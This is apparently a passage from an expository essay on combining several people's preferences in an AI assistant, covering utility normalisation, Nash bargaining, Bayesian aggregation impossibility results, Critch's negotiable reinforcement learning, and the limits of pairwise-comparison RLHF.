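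Equal variance is sensitive even to duplicates. If the original menu lists the city break twice, once for each of two identical hotels, Ben's standard deviation rises to 0.440 and Ana's falls to 0.430. The totals are then 2.55 for A and 2.39 for C, so listing C twice makes the assistant choose A. Equal range doesn't have this problem, because a duplicate can't be better than the best option or worse than the worst. (A duplicate is a redundant option in Börgers and Choo's sense.)

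Designers can avoid both problems by fixing a list of reference outcomes in advance and using it to set everyone's scale, regardless of which outings are available this weekend. But they have to choose what goes on the list. If it includes everything a person could care about, someone who believes in heaven and hell may put the difference between the two at 1 and the difference between the hike and the city at 0.000001, so Ben would decide every outing. A list of ordinary events, such as a missed flight, a week's holiday or a good meal, would probably suit a travel assistant better.

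Schlag (2023) takes the opposite approach and makes the dependence on context explicit. A description of the context specifies which options on the menu matter and which preferences about options outside it matter. This at least forces designers to state these choices, which they might otherwise leave to whoever wrote the menu.

### Nash's product

John Nash proposed a rule in 1950 for two people bargaining over a deal. It starts from a fallback d, the outcome if they don't agree, and chooses the option with the largest product of gains over it:

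(u₁(x) − u₁(d)) × (u₂(x) − u₂(d)).

This rule doesn't need a common scale. Doubling Ana's utilities doubles the product for every option, so their ranking stays the same. Shifting her zero point has no effect either, because the shift cancels out when we subtract her fallback utility.

If staying at home is the fallback, the three rules choose three different weekends:

| | A: hiking | B: lake | C: city |
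|---|---|---|---|
| Equal range (sum) | **1.10** | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Equal variance (sum) | 2.51 | 2.44 | **2.66** |
| Nash's product | 0.10 | **0.20** | 0.05 |

B wins because a product is small whenever one person gains almost nothing. But as we saw, a lottery between A and C can be better than B for both people. If the assistant may use lotteries, a chance p of A and 1 − p of C gives a product of (0.05 + 0.95p)(1 − 0.9p), which is largest at p = 0.53. Ana's expected utility is then 0.55 and Ben's is 0.52, for a product of 0.29. This lottery leaves Ana 0.25 worse off than the cabin (B). It also needs a rule that makes the assistant stick to the result, as does the coin toss that Diamond defended.

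Nash proved that when lotteries are available, his rule is the only one that satisfies four conditions: nobody can gain without someone else losing, people in symmetrical positions gain equally, the result doesn't depend on anyone's scale or zero point, and removing options that weren't chosen changes nothing. The last condition means that neither the caving trip nor a second hotel would affect the result.

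The fallback does affect which lottery is best. Suppose that without an agreement, Ana would visit a friend, which is worth 0.5 to her, while Ben would still stay at home. The best lottery then has a 79% chance of the hike instead of 53%. Ana gets more of what she wants because she needs the agreement less. That is a reasonable prediction of how two people would bargain, but designers who want a fair result may not want an assistant to reward people for having better alternatives. The fallback can also be hard to identify, for example when a public agency's AI system serves thousands of people who never agreed to bargain with one another.

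The post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, about an agent unsure which of several utility functions to follow, distinguishes individual from collective normalisations. An individual normalisation, such as equal range or equal variance, rescales each utility function without using the others. A collective normalisation can use the others, and the post classes Nash's rule as collective. In our example, Nash's lottery also maximises a weighted sum in which each person's weight is 1 divided by their gain (1/0.55 for Ana and 1/0.52 for Ben). But we can calculate those weights only after finding the lottery, and they change with the menu, so an assistant that follows Nash's rule across many decisions isn't maximising one fixed sum.

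The same group includes a rule by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, which gives everyone the same fraction of their largest possible gain. Here that means a 51% chance of the hike, which gives each person 54% of their largest possible gain.

### Money as the common unit

The assistant could also ask each person how much they would pay to get their way, and add up the dollars. Everyone can answer in the same unit, and companies already measure demand this way.

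However, how much people would pay depends on how much they have, so when two people would give up the same share of their savings, the richer one gets their choice. Suppose Ana and Ben would each give up 5% of their savings to choose the weekend. If Ana has $1,000 and Ben has $10,000, she offers $50 and he offers $500, so the assistant books Ben's city break.

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, show how the choice of scale can change a policy. Three households spend 20%, 50% and 80% of their money on the first of two goods, and the third is twice as rich as each of the others. The government can tax either good and raise the same revenue. If it adds up the households' losses in money, valued at fixed reference prices, it gets 1.55 for taxing the first good and 1.31 for taxing the second, so it taxes the second. If it adds up their proportional losses in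 consumption, it gets 0.65 and 0.88, so it taxes the first.

The money calculation multiplies each household's loss by its wealth, so the third household's dislike of the first tax counts double. If we remove that factor but keep the reference prices, the losses are 0.97 and 1.11, so taxing the first good again causes the smaller loss. Proportional losses aren't neutral either, because they count a 1% cut in consumption as equally bad for a rich household and a poor one.

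Normalising utilities doesn't necessarily help the poorer person. Suppose Ana and Ben have $100 to divide and get nothing if they disagree. Ben is rich enough that his utility is linear over these amounts, while Ana, who is poorer, has a utility equal to the square root of what she gets. Maximising the product of their utilities, as in Nash's solution, gives Ana $33 and Ben $67. Scaling each utility to run from 0 to 1 and maximising the sum gives her only $25. Both rules use only how each person values amounts up to $100 relative to one another, so neither reflects Ana's greater need. Designers who want to give weight to need have to add information about it, such as her income.

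### A common unit for utility

Caradonna and Raines also ask when it is consistent to treat different people's utilities as if they were in the same unit. They define a unit as a way of shifting any social state by an amount t, written φₜ(x), so that shifting by s and then by t is the same as shifting by s + t. The shift is a common unit if it raises everyone's utility by exactly t:

uᵢ(φₜ(x)) = uᵢ(x) + t for every person i and every state x where the shift is possible.

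Utilities are interpersonally comparable in this sense when some change would raise everyone's utility by the same amount. For example, if each person's utility is a dollar amount plus something that doesn't depend on wealth, then giving everyone t more dollars provides a common unit. More often the change is less familiar, such as moving probability from one outcome to another.

They then consider a planner who uses only differences measured in the common unit, satisfies a strong unanimity condition and Arrow's independence condition, and treats people symmetrically. The planner must maximise the sum of the comparable utilities. The remaining question is which unit to use, and for lotteries over amounts of money, different units lead to rules we have already met:

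- **Harsanyi's weighted sum.** The unit moves a fixed amount of probability from some prizes to others, in a pattern everyone likes. To make this change worth the same to everyone, we divide each person's vNM utilities by what it is worth to them. Different patterns give different weights.
- **Equal range.** This unit moves probability from the smallest prize to the largest. The whole distance from worst to best is then the same for everyone.
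- **Nash's product.** This unit multiplies the chance of every prize except the smallest by the same factor, at the expense of the smallest. Everyone's gain over the smallest prize grows by that factor, so the logarithm of each gain rises by the same amount. The comparable utilities are these logarithms, and maximising their sum is the same as maximising the product of the gains.

If people's preferences are varied enough, these units and combinations of them are the only ones possible. This partly answers the objection that it is arbitrary to add vNM utilities instead of their squares or cubes, because no other representation of the same preferences has a common unit, apart from the logarithms and the mixed cases.

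Choosing a unit still means judging that a particular change matters equally to everyone. We can see this by trying different units on Ana and Ben's weekend, using a small chance of staying at home as the starting point.

| Change that counts the same for both | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| From staying at home to the lake | 1.65 | 2.00 | **4.06** |
| From staying at home to the city | **20.10** | 16.25 | 2.00 |
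| From staying at home to a 51–49 lottery between hiking and the city | **2.05** | 1.95 | 1.95 |

With the first unit, the lake has to be worth 1 to both people, so we divide Ana's utilities by 0.8 and Ben's by 0.25. With the second, we divide Ana's by 0.05 because she hardly cares about the city, so her preference for hiking counts 20 times as much. The third unit is worth about 0.54 to each of them, so we divide both by the same number and get the equal-range ranking. Any of these units makes the sum consistent. Caradonna and Raines accept that choosing among them requires further economic or ethical considerations, and they don't claim that comparable utilities reflect what people feel.

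Under their definition, the utilities of two people with identical preferences have a common unit only if those utilities are the same up to a constant. A utility monster with the same preferences as Ana could therefore never count for more than Ana.

Some cases also have no common unit. If the only options are the hike and the city break, anything that helps Ana hurts Ben, so no shift benefits both. Equal range still gives an answer, a tie at 1 each. Caradonna and Raines's derivation of the equal-range rule assumes that the prizes are amounts of money, so everyone shares the same best and worst outcome. For most decisions an assistant makes, people don't agree on which outcome is best. In our weekend example, the unit that reproduced equal range was a specially chosen lottery, which is much harder to defend as equally good for both people than a move from nothing to the top prize.

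### When people only accept or reject

Some people and organisations won't answer detailed questions about their utilities, but will say whether a proposal is acceptable. *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Teh and Goldberg, 2026) studies what an AI developer can do with these answers.

In their example, a developer has two versions of a chatbot and can send each conversation to one of them at random. The cautious version gives harmful replies to 0.1% of risky prompts and refuses 15% of harmless requests. The permissive version's rates are 0.9% and 3%. A safety team accepts at most 0.5% harmful replies, and a customer accepts at most 10% refusals. Sending 55% of conversations to the cautious version satisfies both, with rates of 0.46% and 9.6%. Then a regulator caps harmful replies at 0.3%. Meeting that cap requires sending at least 75% of conversations to the cautious version, but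 the customer's limit allows at most 58%, so no mixture satisfies everyone.

Minimising the number of parties who object ignores how badly each requirement is missed. The customer alone objects to a 75% share and to a 100% share, although refusals are two points over the limit in the first case and five in the second. Each party is modelled as having a score for every version and accepting a mixture when its expected score reaches a threshold. These scores have no fixed scale, so neither do the shortfalls, which means they can't simply be added up.

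Teh and Goldberg instead measure how far a rejected mixture is from the boundary between what a party accepts and what it rejects. The distance is in probabilities, so it doesn't depend on the party's scale:

vᵢ(x) = (threshold − expected score of x) / ‖wᵢ‖,

where wᵢ is the list of party i's scores with their mean subtracted, and ‖wᵢ‖ is its length. The distance is 0 if the party accepts x. To combine parties, they take the average of vᵢ(x)ᵖ and then its p-th root. With p at 1, this is the average distance, and higher values of p put more weight on whoever is furthest from an acceptable mixture.

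In the example, any p above 1 leads to the midpoint between the two limits, with two-thirds of conversations going to the cautious version. Harmful replies are then 0.37%, above the regulator's limit of 0.3%, and refusals are 11%, above the customer's limit of 10%.

Teh and Goldberg write that their results don't rely on interpersonal comparisons of utility. Learning the boundaries doesn't require such comparisons, but combining the distances does, because it treats equal distances as equally serious for everyone. The divisor ‖wᵢ‖ is the standard deviation of the party's scores multiplied by the square root of the number of versions. That number is the same for all parties, so this is the equal-variance rule applied to shortfalls. In the chatbot example, moving 10% of conversations to the cautious version lowers harmful replies by 0.08 percentage points and raises refusals by 1.2, and the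 method treats these changes as equally important. If the permissive version had a harmful-reply rate of 1.7% instead, the method would treat a 0.16-point drop in harmful replies as equal to the same 1.2-point rise in refusals. The rate at which the method trades safety against helpfulness therefore depends on which versions the developer happened to build.

Enough yes-or-no answers usually determine a party's whole vNM utility function, except for its scale and zero point. This works if the party accepts some version with room to spare, because the answers then determine the exact boundary between the mixtures it accepts and those it rejects. The difficult case is a party that only just accepts one of three versions and rejects every mixture that includes the others. Its answers would be the same whether the other versions were slightly worse or disastrous. In this case, Teh and Goldberg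 assume the largest distance that fits the answers, and they prove that no method based on such answers can avoid some loss in the worst case.

Learning a party's boundary can also take too many questions. In simulations with ten versions, learning one party's boundary exactly took 109 questions. With 1,000 simulated parties and a limit of 3,200 questions in total, asking 80 parties 40 questions each worked best in one of the two populations tested and about as well as anything else in the other. The main results assume that every answer is correct, which is more realistic for an automated test with a fixed pass mark than for a person.

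Teh and Goldberg also warn against using the method to trade away safety requirements that must hold without exception. Such requirements should limit which mixtures the developer considers. If the regulator's cap is one of them, at least 75% of conversations have to go to the cautious version, and the lowest refusal rate the developer can offer the customer is 12%.

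## When people disagree about the facts as well as the goals

The lottery questions that produced Ana's and Ben's utilities included every probability, so neither had to estimate one. Real policies don't come with agreed probabilities. Two people can want fewer floods and still disagree about whether a barrier would prevent them.

Suppose Ana and Ben share an assistant that has one travel voucher to allocate. Each assigns a utility of 1 to getting the whole voucher, 0.5 to getting half, and 0 to getting nothing. Ana thinks there is a 90% chance that rail workers will strike next month, and Ben thinks there is a 10% chance.

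| | If there is a strike | If there is no strike | Ana expects | Ben expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | Ana gets the voucher | Ben gets the voucher | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Split | Half each | Half each | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both prefer the bet. Now suppose the assistant represents the pair by a single probability p of a strike, a weight a on Ana's utility and a weight 1 − a on Ben's. It values the split at 0.5 and the bet at

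a·p + (1 − a)·(1 − p).

With equal weights, the bet is worth 0.5 whatever p is, so the assistant is indifferent even though both people prefer the bet. It ranks the bet higher only if it gives more weight to the person it agrees with about the strike, which means Ana if it thinks a strike is likely and Ben if it thinks a strike is unlikely.

### Why one probability and one set of weights fail

Slightly favoring one person isn't enough either. Suppose the assistant could also give a voucher to both people or to neither, and could decide by drawing numbered balls, with odds that everyone agrees on.

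1. For draws with agreed chances, Harsanyi's theorem applies, so the collective utility is a weighted sum. With weights that add up to 1, a 60% chance of vouchers for both is worth 0.6.
2. Consider the option "vouchers for both if there is a strike". Ana values it at 0.9 and Ben at 0.1, so both prefer a draw that gives them vouchers with any chance above 90%. By unanimity, p can't be above 0.9. By the same reasoning, it can't be below 0.1.
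3. Both value the original bet at 0.9, so they prefer it to a draw for two vouchers with any chance below 90%. The bet must therefore be collectively worth at least 0.9.
4. The bet's collective value is a weighted average of p and 1 − p, and neither is above 0.9. The average reaches 0.9 only if a = 1 and p = 0.9, or a = 0 and p = 0.1.

The assistant has to take both its utilities and its beliefs from one person and ignore the other. If we also require it to favour an option whenever one person gains and nobody loses, both people must get positive weight, so there is no solution.

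*Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin, 1995) proves general versions of both results for people who satisfy Savage's axioms, under technical conditions that rule out some special relationships between their beliefs or utilities. An earlier paper, *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979), considers procedures that can combine any set of opinions. It assumes that the group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs and its values only on their values. It also requires the group to adopt any belief that all its members share, and never to choose an option when another would be better for everyone. Only a dictatorial rule for beliefs, under which the group always adopts the same member's beliefs, meets these conditions.

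Giving the collective something more flexible than a single probability is not enough in itself to escape the impossibility. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) extends that result to a more general class of collective preferences.

### Letting the assistant settle the bet

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, keeps unanimity but drops the requirement of a single probability distribution. He imagines two countries or companies that could share one powerful AI system instead of racing to build rival ones. They are more likely to cooperate if the system's policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for both when each judges by its own beliefs.

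To find such a policy for the voucher, give Ana's and Ben's expectations equal starting weights. Let x be what the assistant does if there is a strike and y what it does otherwise. It maximises

[0.9·u(Ana, x) + 0.1·u(Ana, y)] + [0.1·u(Ben, x) + 0.9·u(Ben, y)].

We can regroup the same four terms by event instead of by person:

[0.9·u(Ana, x) + 0.1·u(Ben, x)] + [0.1·u(Ana, y) + 0.9·u(Ben, y)].

The assistant can choose x and y separately. If the strike happens, the assistant maximises the first bracket, where the weights on Ana's and Ben's utilities have moved from 1:1 to 9:1, so Ana gets the voucher. If there is no strike, the weights move to 1:9 and Ben gets it.

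In general, the rule multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what the assistant then observed. Critch proves that a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it follows this rule from some pair of starting weights. The rule resembles Bayes' rule for updating beliefs, but it changes how much weight the system gives each person's goals. If Ana and Ben had the same beliefs, the rule would always multiply both weights by the same number and so reduce to Harsanyi's fixed weights.

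With fixed equal weights, the assistant could still pick the bet by luck, since every way of allocating one voucher has the same total, 1. Critch rules this out with an example in which a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half at 20. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives Alice the cake when it looks red and Bob the cake when it looks green, each expects 27. A robot with fixed weights halves the cake if Alice has between a third and two-thirds of the total weight, and otherwise gives all of it to the person with more weight. Either way, at least one of them expects less than 27.

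Small disagreements can eventually determine who controls the system. Suppose Ana thinks each train has a 60% chance of being late and Ben thinks 40%. Each late train multiplies Ana's weight relative to Ben's by 1.5, and each on-time train divides it by 1.5. After 100 trains, 60 of them late, her relative weight has grown about 3,300-fold.

Critch's rule avoids the impossibility because the value it gives an outcome depends on which event has occurred. Ana having the voucher counts for 0.9 after a strike and 0.1 otherwise, although neither person cares about the strike itself. In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin shows that the impossibility disappears if values may depend on events without restriction. But then nobody can infer a definite probability from the collective's choices.

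Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple agent of this kind and ran it on a small grid called FrozenLake. The agent serves two people. The first wants it to reach goal 1 and believes every move works. The second wants it to reach goal 2 and believes 20% of moves fail, sending the agent to a neighbouring square.

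When every move worked, the agent first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves in a row. The second person gave eight successes a probability of only 0.8⁸, or 17%, so the first person's relative weight had grown about sixfold. In a world where moves could fail, the agent's first move failed. The first person had considered that impossible, so their weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2.

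Desai and colleagues also worried that a losing party might abandon the agreement. They ran 100 simulations from each point along the agent's path to estimate how much reward the losing person would still expect. When the second person was losing, their expected reward stayed high until the agent turned, then dropped sharply. The first person's expected reward collapsed after the failed move. These simulations show that the program behaves as the theorem predicts, but not whether a company or country would keep to such a deal after losing.

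The rule also assumes that Ana and Ben know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Ben has seen evidence that Ana hasn't, she may want to learn from him before betting against him, and Critch leaves that exchange of information as an open problem. His argument for shifting the weights depends on people having accepted the bet. If a public agency shifted weight towards better forecasters, people with less access to information would lose influence without having agreed to risk it.

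### Agreement that rests on contradictory beliefs

Ana and Ben can't both be right about the strike. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997), Mongin argues that an agreement like theirs has no moral force. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some dislike the country's old way of life and expect the bridge to end it, while the others love that way of life and expect it to survive. Mongin argues that these preferences alone don't give an outside observer a reason to build the bridge. The reasons behind them might, but here those reasons conflict.

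*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives a starker case. Two gentlemen agree to a duel. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to calling off the duel and −5 to losing, which would be fatal. Each is at least 85% sure that he will win, so fighting has an expected utility of at least 0.85 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10 for each of them. But if we put their utilities on one scale, the total is −4 whoever wins, compared with 0 if they call off the duel.

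The cake bet has a milder form of the same defect, because the total is 30 whatever colour the robot sees, compared with 40 if it halves the cake. The voucher bet doesn't have this defect, because the total is 1 either way. Contradictory beliefs therefore seem a stronger objection to some bets than to others.

Gilboa and colleagues propose applying unanimity only to options where everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome. They prove that society satisfies this condition exactly when its utility is a linear combination of people's utilities and its probabilities are a linear combination of their probabilities. Early in the proof, they consider an event that everyone gives a 50% chance. Everyone is indifferent between "x if it happens, y if not" and the reverse, so society must be indifferent too, and must therefore also give the event a 50% chance.

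An assistant that averages Ana's and Ben's beliefs gives the strike a 50% chance. If it also weights their utilities equally, it is indifferent between the voucher bet and the split, and it would call off the duel. Gilboa and colleagues say only that society can't justify the duel by pointing to the duellists' agreement, not that it should never take place.

Their condition doesn't cover some harmless agreements. Suppose Ana and Ben both want a picnic if the chance of sunshine is above 50%, and Ana puts it at 90% and Ben at 60%. They disagree about the probability, so the restricted condition doesn't apply. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, suggest the less restrictive test of whether some shared belief could justify everyone's preference. A 70% chance of sunshine would justify the picnic for both. No single probability would make both want the voucher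 bet, since Ana would want it only if a strike were more likely than not, and Ben only if it were less likely than not.

*Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a similar example, in which supporters and opponents of an amendment all welcome a two-thirds voting rule because each side believes that more than two-thirds of voters agree with it. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) shows that the problem can arise even among people who accept the same range of probabilities. If both duellists considered every chance from 10% to 90% plausible, each could find one that justified fighting, although the total would be −4 at every chance in that range. The paper avoids the resulting impossibility by applying its version of unanimity only in cases of common taste.

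### Information that people have not shared

People can agree on a probability and all be wrong in a way that an observer could detect. Mongin illustrates this with an urn of mostly black balls. Suppose 10% are white. Ana and Ben each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Each expects the other to have drawn black, so someone who drew white expects a total of one white ball, and someone who drew black expects none. If both tell the assistant that an odd total is more likely than an even one, both must have drawn white. The total is therefore two, and the assistant should reject their shared opinion.

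Averaging beliefs can also lose information that people hold between them. Suppose one of three trains will leave first. Ana knows that it isn't train 1, Ben knows that it isn't train 2, and each considers the other two equally likely. Both give train 3 a 50% chance, and so does their average, although together they know enough to be certain. An assistant using the average would choose a 60% chance of a prize over a bet on train 3 for the same prize. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) calls this problem complementary ignorance. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes the related objection to restricted unanimity that a planner who knows enough about people's beliefs to apply it already knows enough to pool their private information.

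A geometric average would give the right answer here. It multiplies people's probabilities for each possibility, takes the appropriate root and rescales the results to add up to 1. Train 3 is the only possibility that neither person has ruled out, so it gets 100%. More generally, *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) proves that, under mild conditions, a group that maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule must combine utilities linearly and beliefs geometrically.

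Suppose Ana and Ben agree that a news report is twice as likely if a strike is coming. If the assistant takes an ordinary average of their beliefs and then updates on the report, it gets a 67% chance of a strike. If it updates each person's beliefs first and then averages them, it gets 56%. The geometric average gives 67% in either order, but it also lets one person rule out a possibility for both. If Ana is mistakenly certain that train 1 won't leave first, the geometric average gives zero probability to train 1 leaving first, and no later evidence can raise it.

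### When the AI knows better

Now suppose the assistant has seen the result of the union's ballot and puts the chance of a strike at 99%. Critch's rule doesn't use this forecast directly, because it judges each person's prospects by that person's beliefs. The ballot matters only as much as Ana and Ben think it does. If Ben thinks this result is 99 times as likely when a strike is coming as when one isn't, his probability of a strike rises from 10% to 92%. If he thinks the ballot means nothing, the assistant keeps using 10% for him and might leave him booked on a train that it is almost sure won't run.

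Under restricted unanimity, the assistant still can't rely on the ballot. If Ana and Ben both gave the strike a 10% chance, the theorem of Gilboa and colleagues would require the group's probability to be 10% too. Designers who want the assistant to use 99% have to take only utilities from people and probabilities from the assistant. Mongin's urn example supports this when the assistant really is better informed. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) similarly describes a decision maker who distrusts a panel of experts and chooses a safe option against their unanimous view. But an overconfident AI would also overrule everyone, and the people it serves might not be able to tell it from a better-informed one.

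The assistant should usually show Ana and Ben the ballot before it acts. If the ballot raises Ben's probability of a strike to 92%, he expects only 0.08 from the voucher bet and no longer wants it. If he still expects no strike after examining the ballot, the assistant can reasonably let him stake his own half of a voucher. The assistant has much less reason to go along with a bet that destroys value, as the duel does, or one whose losses fall on people who never agreed to it.

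This advice is harder to follow when the parties are rival countries that distrust each other's forecasts and the AI's. If designers refuse to let them bet on their disagreement, the countries might not cooperate at all, and each might build its own system. Designers might then accept Critch's rule to get an agreement, even if they agree with Mongin that the countries' shared support for the policy is no evidence that it is good.

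## What pairwise comparisons reveal in place of lotteries

Ana's 0.7 came from questions about chances. RLHF uses choices between two outputs, much as some transplant researchers ask which of two patients should get an organ. The developer still needs numbers to weigh gains against losses, because training that improves a language model's answers to one prompt can worsen its answers to another. Those numbers come from how often people choose each output.

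### How RLHF fits a reward

RLHF has three steps:

1. People compare pairs of outputs, and the developer records which one they prefer.
2. The developer fits a reward model r to these choices by maximum likelihood, using the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt x, the chance that someone prefers output y to output y′ is s(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where s(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).
3. The developer trains the language model to write outputs with a high reward, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The new policy π maximises E[r(x, y)] − λ·KL(π ‖ π_ref). Here π_ref is the reference policy, meaning the model before this step, KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

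A popular alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), merges the last two steps and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. It leads to the same policy under the usual assumptions.

If people prefer y to y′ with probability P, the Bradley–Terry formula gives

r(x, y) − r(x, y′) = ln(P / (1 − P)).

A difference in reward expresses how often one output is chosen over another, on a different scale. An output that is chosen over its rival 73% of the time gets a reward 1 higher than the rival's. At 88% the difference is 2, and at 99% it is 4.6.

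Chen and Liu used the same curve for choices between lotteries, but it mattered less there. The odds at which a person switched would show how far apart three outcomes are, even if that person never made a mistake. In RLHF, all the information about how much better one output is than another comes from people's inconsistency. If Ana always picked the better of two outputs, her choices would give only their order.

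Reward differences would measure utility differences if a given gap in utility always produced the same rate of inconsistent choices. But how reliably people choose also depends on how easy the difference is to see.

| Change to an answer | How often people prefer the new version | Gain in reward | What is at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing an obvious typo | 99% | 4.6 | Very little |
| Correcting an obviously dangerous drug dose | 99% | 4.6 | Possibly a life |
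| Correcting a dangerous dose that most people overlook | 60% | 0.4 | Possibly a life |

The first two rows follow an example in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025). The paper adds that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of any given pair, so the developer doesn't observe how often each output would win. The reward model has to estimate that frequency from choices between other outputs.

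### Two prompts that comparisons can't weigh

Whitfill and Slocum ask what comparisons can tell a developer who has a single, consistent set of preferences over whole language models. A language model gives each prompt a lottery over outputs, so the vNM axioms can apply to these preferences. If they do, there is a reward r such that the developer ranks models by

Σₓ Σᵧ π(y | x)·r(x, y).

How often each prompt comes up is already included in r. The zero point of r can differ between prompts, but the scale has to be the same for all of them. Comparing two answers to the same prompt gives no information about that scale.

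The proof of their impossibility theorem needs only two prompts, a medical question and a request for proofreading. Two models differ only in that the first gives the better answer to the medical question and the second gives the better answer to the proofreading request. Two developers agree on which answer to each prompt is better, but one runs a health service and prefers to release the first model, while the other runs a publishing service and prefers to release the second. The developers' comparison data are identical, however many comparisons they collect. An algorithm that uses only these data must therefore choose the same model for both developers, which is the wrong choice for one of them.

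Methods that record only which output won, including RLHF and DPO, therefore cannot guarantee the best available model. Counting wins across prompts doesn't help, because a small improvement counts as much as a large one. In Whitfill and Slocum's illustration, one model corrects a critical medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100, while the other makes stylistic improvements worth 0.2 each on two other prompts. The second model wins on two of the three prompts but is much worse overall.

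The theorem matters only if the developer has to trade one prompt off against another. If one of the available models were best on every prompt, an order would be enough to find it. Training does make such trade-offs. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 prompts during a DPO training run and found that 27% had a higher loss than at the start, although the average loss fell. The theorem also assumes that comparisons contain no errors. If repeated comparisons gave inconsistent answers, the Bradley–Terry model could derive a scale from them, but it would be the scale in the table above, on which the typo and the dose count equally.

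We could tell the two developers apart by asking each whether they would give up a guaranteed correction of the typo for a 1% chance of correcting the dose. Whitfill and Slocum use money instead of lotteries, and mention lottery choices as a method for future work.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

In their experiment, labellers chose the better of two outputs and then stated the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. If w is the amount for moving from output y to output y′, the developer picks the reward that minimises the sum of

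(r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)²

over all the judgments. Whitfill and Slocum also give a version of DPO that trains directly on the amounts.

Five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, gave more than 25,000 judgments. The pairs came from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic and from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. The labellers reported that stating an amount took 6–10% longer than choosing alone. They agreed about 67% of the time on a small set of pairs that Whitfill and Slocum used to check consistency. One of the high amounts was for an answer about data structures over a spreadsheet error message, and one of the low amounts was for a slightly more formal definition of "nuclear family".

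A model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% lower squared error than one trained on the choices alone, so the amounts contain information that a Bradley–Terry fit doesn't recover. But we would expect a model trained on amounts to be better at predicting amounts, and the result doesn't show that the amounts measure what is at stake. Whitfill and Slocum note that the amounts cluster more tightly than a Bradley–Terry curve would imply. This is weak evidence against the Bradley–Terry model, because the model describes the errors people make on one pair, not the spread of values across thousands of different pairs.

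They then compared the two kinds of training on several tests.

| Test | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Selects the model that the labeller prefers overall | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| Ranks the labeller's preferred output higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighting pairs by the stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, only pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, only pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
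| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The first row is the most direct test of the theory. Two artificial models differed on only three prompts, so a labeller could say which model they preferred overall. In the 48 of 401 cases where the two methods disagreed, the labeller liked the model selected by training on amounts at least as much as the other model 92% of the time, compared with 33% for the model selected by training on choices. However, Whitfill and Slocum chose this design from several pilots because its early results were promising, which may have inflated the gap.

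The remaining rows come from fine-tuning Mistral-7B, a small and now old language model. Their results fit the prediction that amounts shift effort from style to substance without making the model right more often. But the differences are small, Whitfill and Slocum give no error bars, and 51% is barely better than a coin toss. When they changed the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model, the figures in the second row ranged from 34% to 65%, so that setting mattered at least as much as the kind of feedback.

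In a simulation, an existing reward model replaced the labellers. Training on the exact differences between its scores led to an average score 50% higher than training only on which output scored better. People are far less exact when they state how much they prefer one output to another, so the 50% gain is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

### What a stated payment assumes

To treat these amounts as utilities, a developer has to accept several assumptions:

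- Every dollar matters equally to the labeller, however many they have already spent. Economists call such preferences quasi-linear in money.
- Labellers would really pay what they say. Nobody charged them, though Whitfill and Slocum cite research that finds stated and actual payments to be fairly similar.
- Dividing each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation makes them comparable. This is the equal-variance rule for putting people on one scale. If one labeller happened to see mostly medical questions and another mostly trivia, it would shrink the medical amounts relative to the trivia.
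- Labellers notice what is wrong with an answer, and care about it as much as the person who will act on it. Someone who overlooks the wrong dose will offer nothing for the correction.

Even an honest payment can differ from a lottery-based utility, because it measures what someone would give up for certain. Suppose Ana has $100, and her vNM utility is the square root of the money she has left, plus 5 if the assistant corrects a wrong departure time and 1 if it corrects a wrong platform number. She would pay up to $75 for the first correction, since √100 − √25 = 5, and up to $19 for the second, since √100 − √81 = 1. The departure time correction is therefore worth about 3.9 times as much as the platform correction when measured by her payments, but 5 times as much when measured by her choices between gambles. She would trade a certain platform correction for any chance above 20% of a departure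 time correction, but an assistant that used the dollar amounts would require a chance of about 25%.

For answers worth a few cents, the two ratios are almost the same. They differ when the stakes are high, because nobody can pay more than they have. Dollar values are therefore most likely to be too low for corrections that might save a life.

### One reward model for many people

The developer in Whitfill and Slocum's theorem has one set of preferences, but RLHF usually fits a single reward model to comparisons pooled from many people. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe this model as the utility function of a "mythical" user and ask how well a policy trained for that user serves real users.

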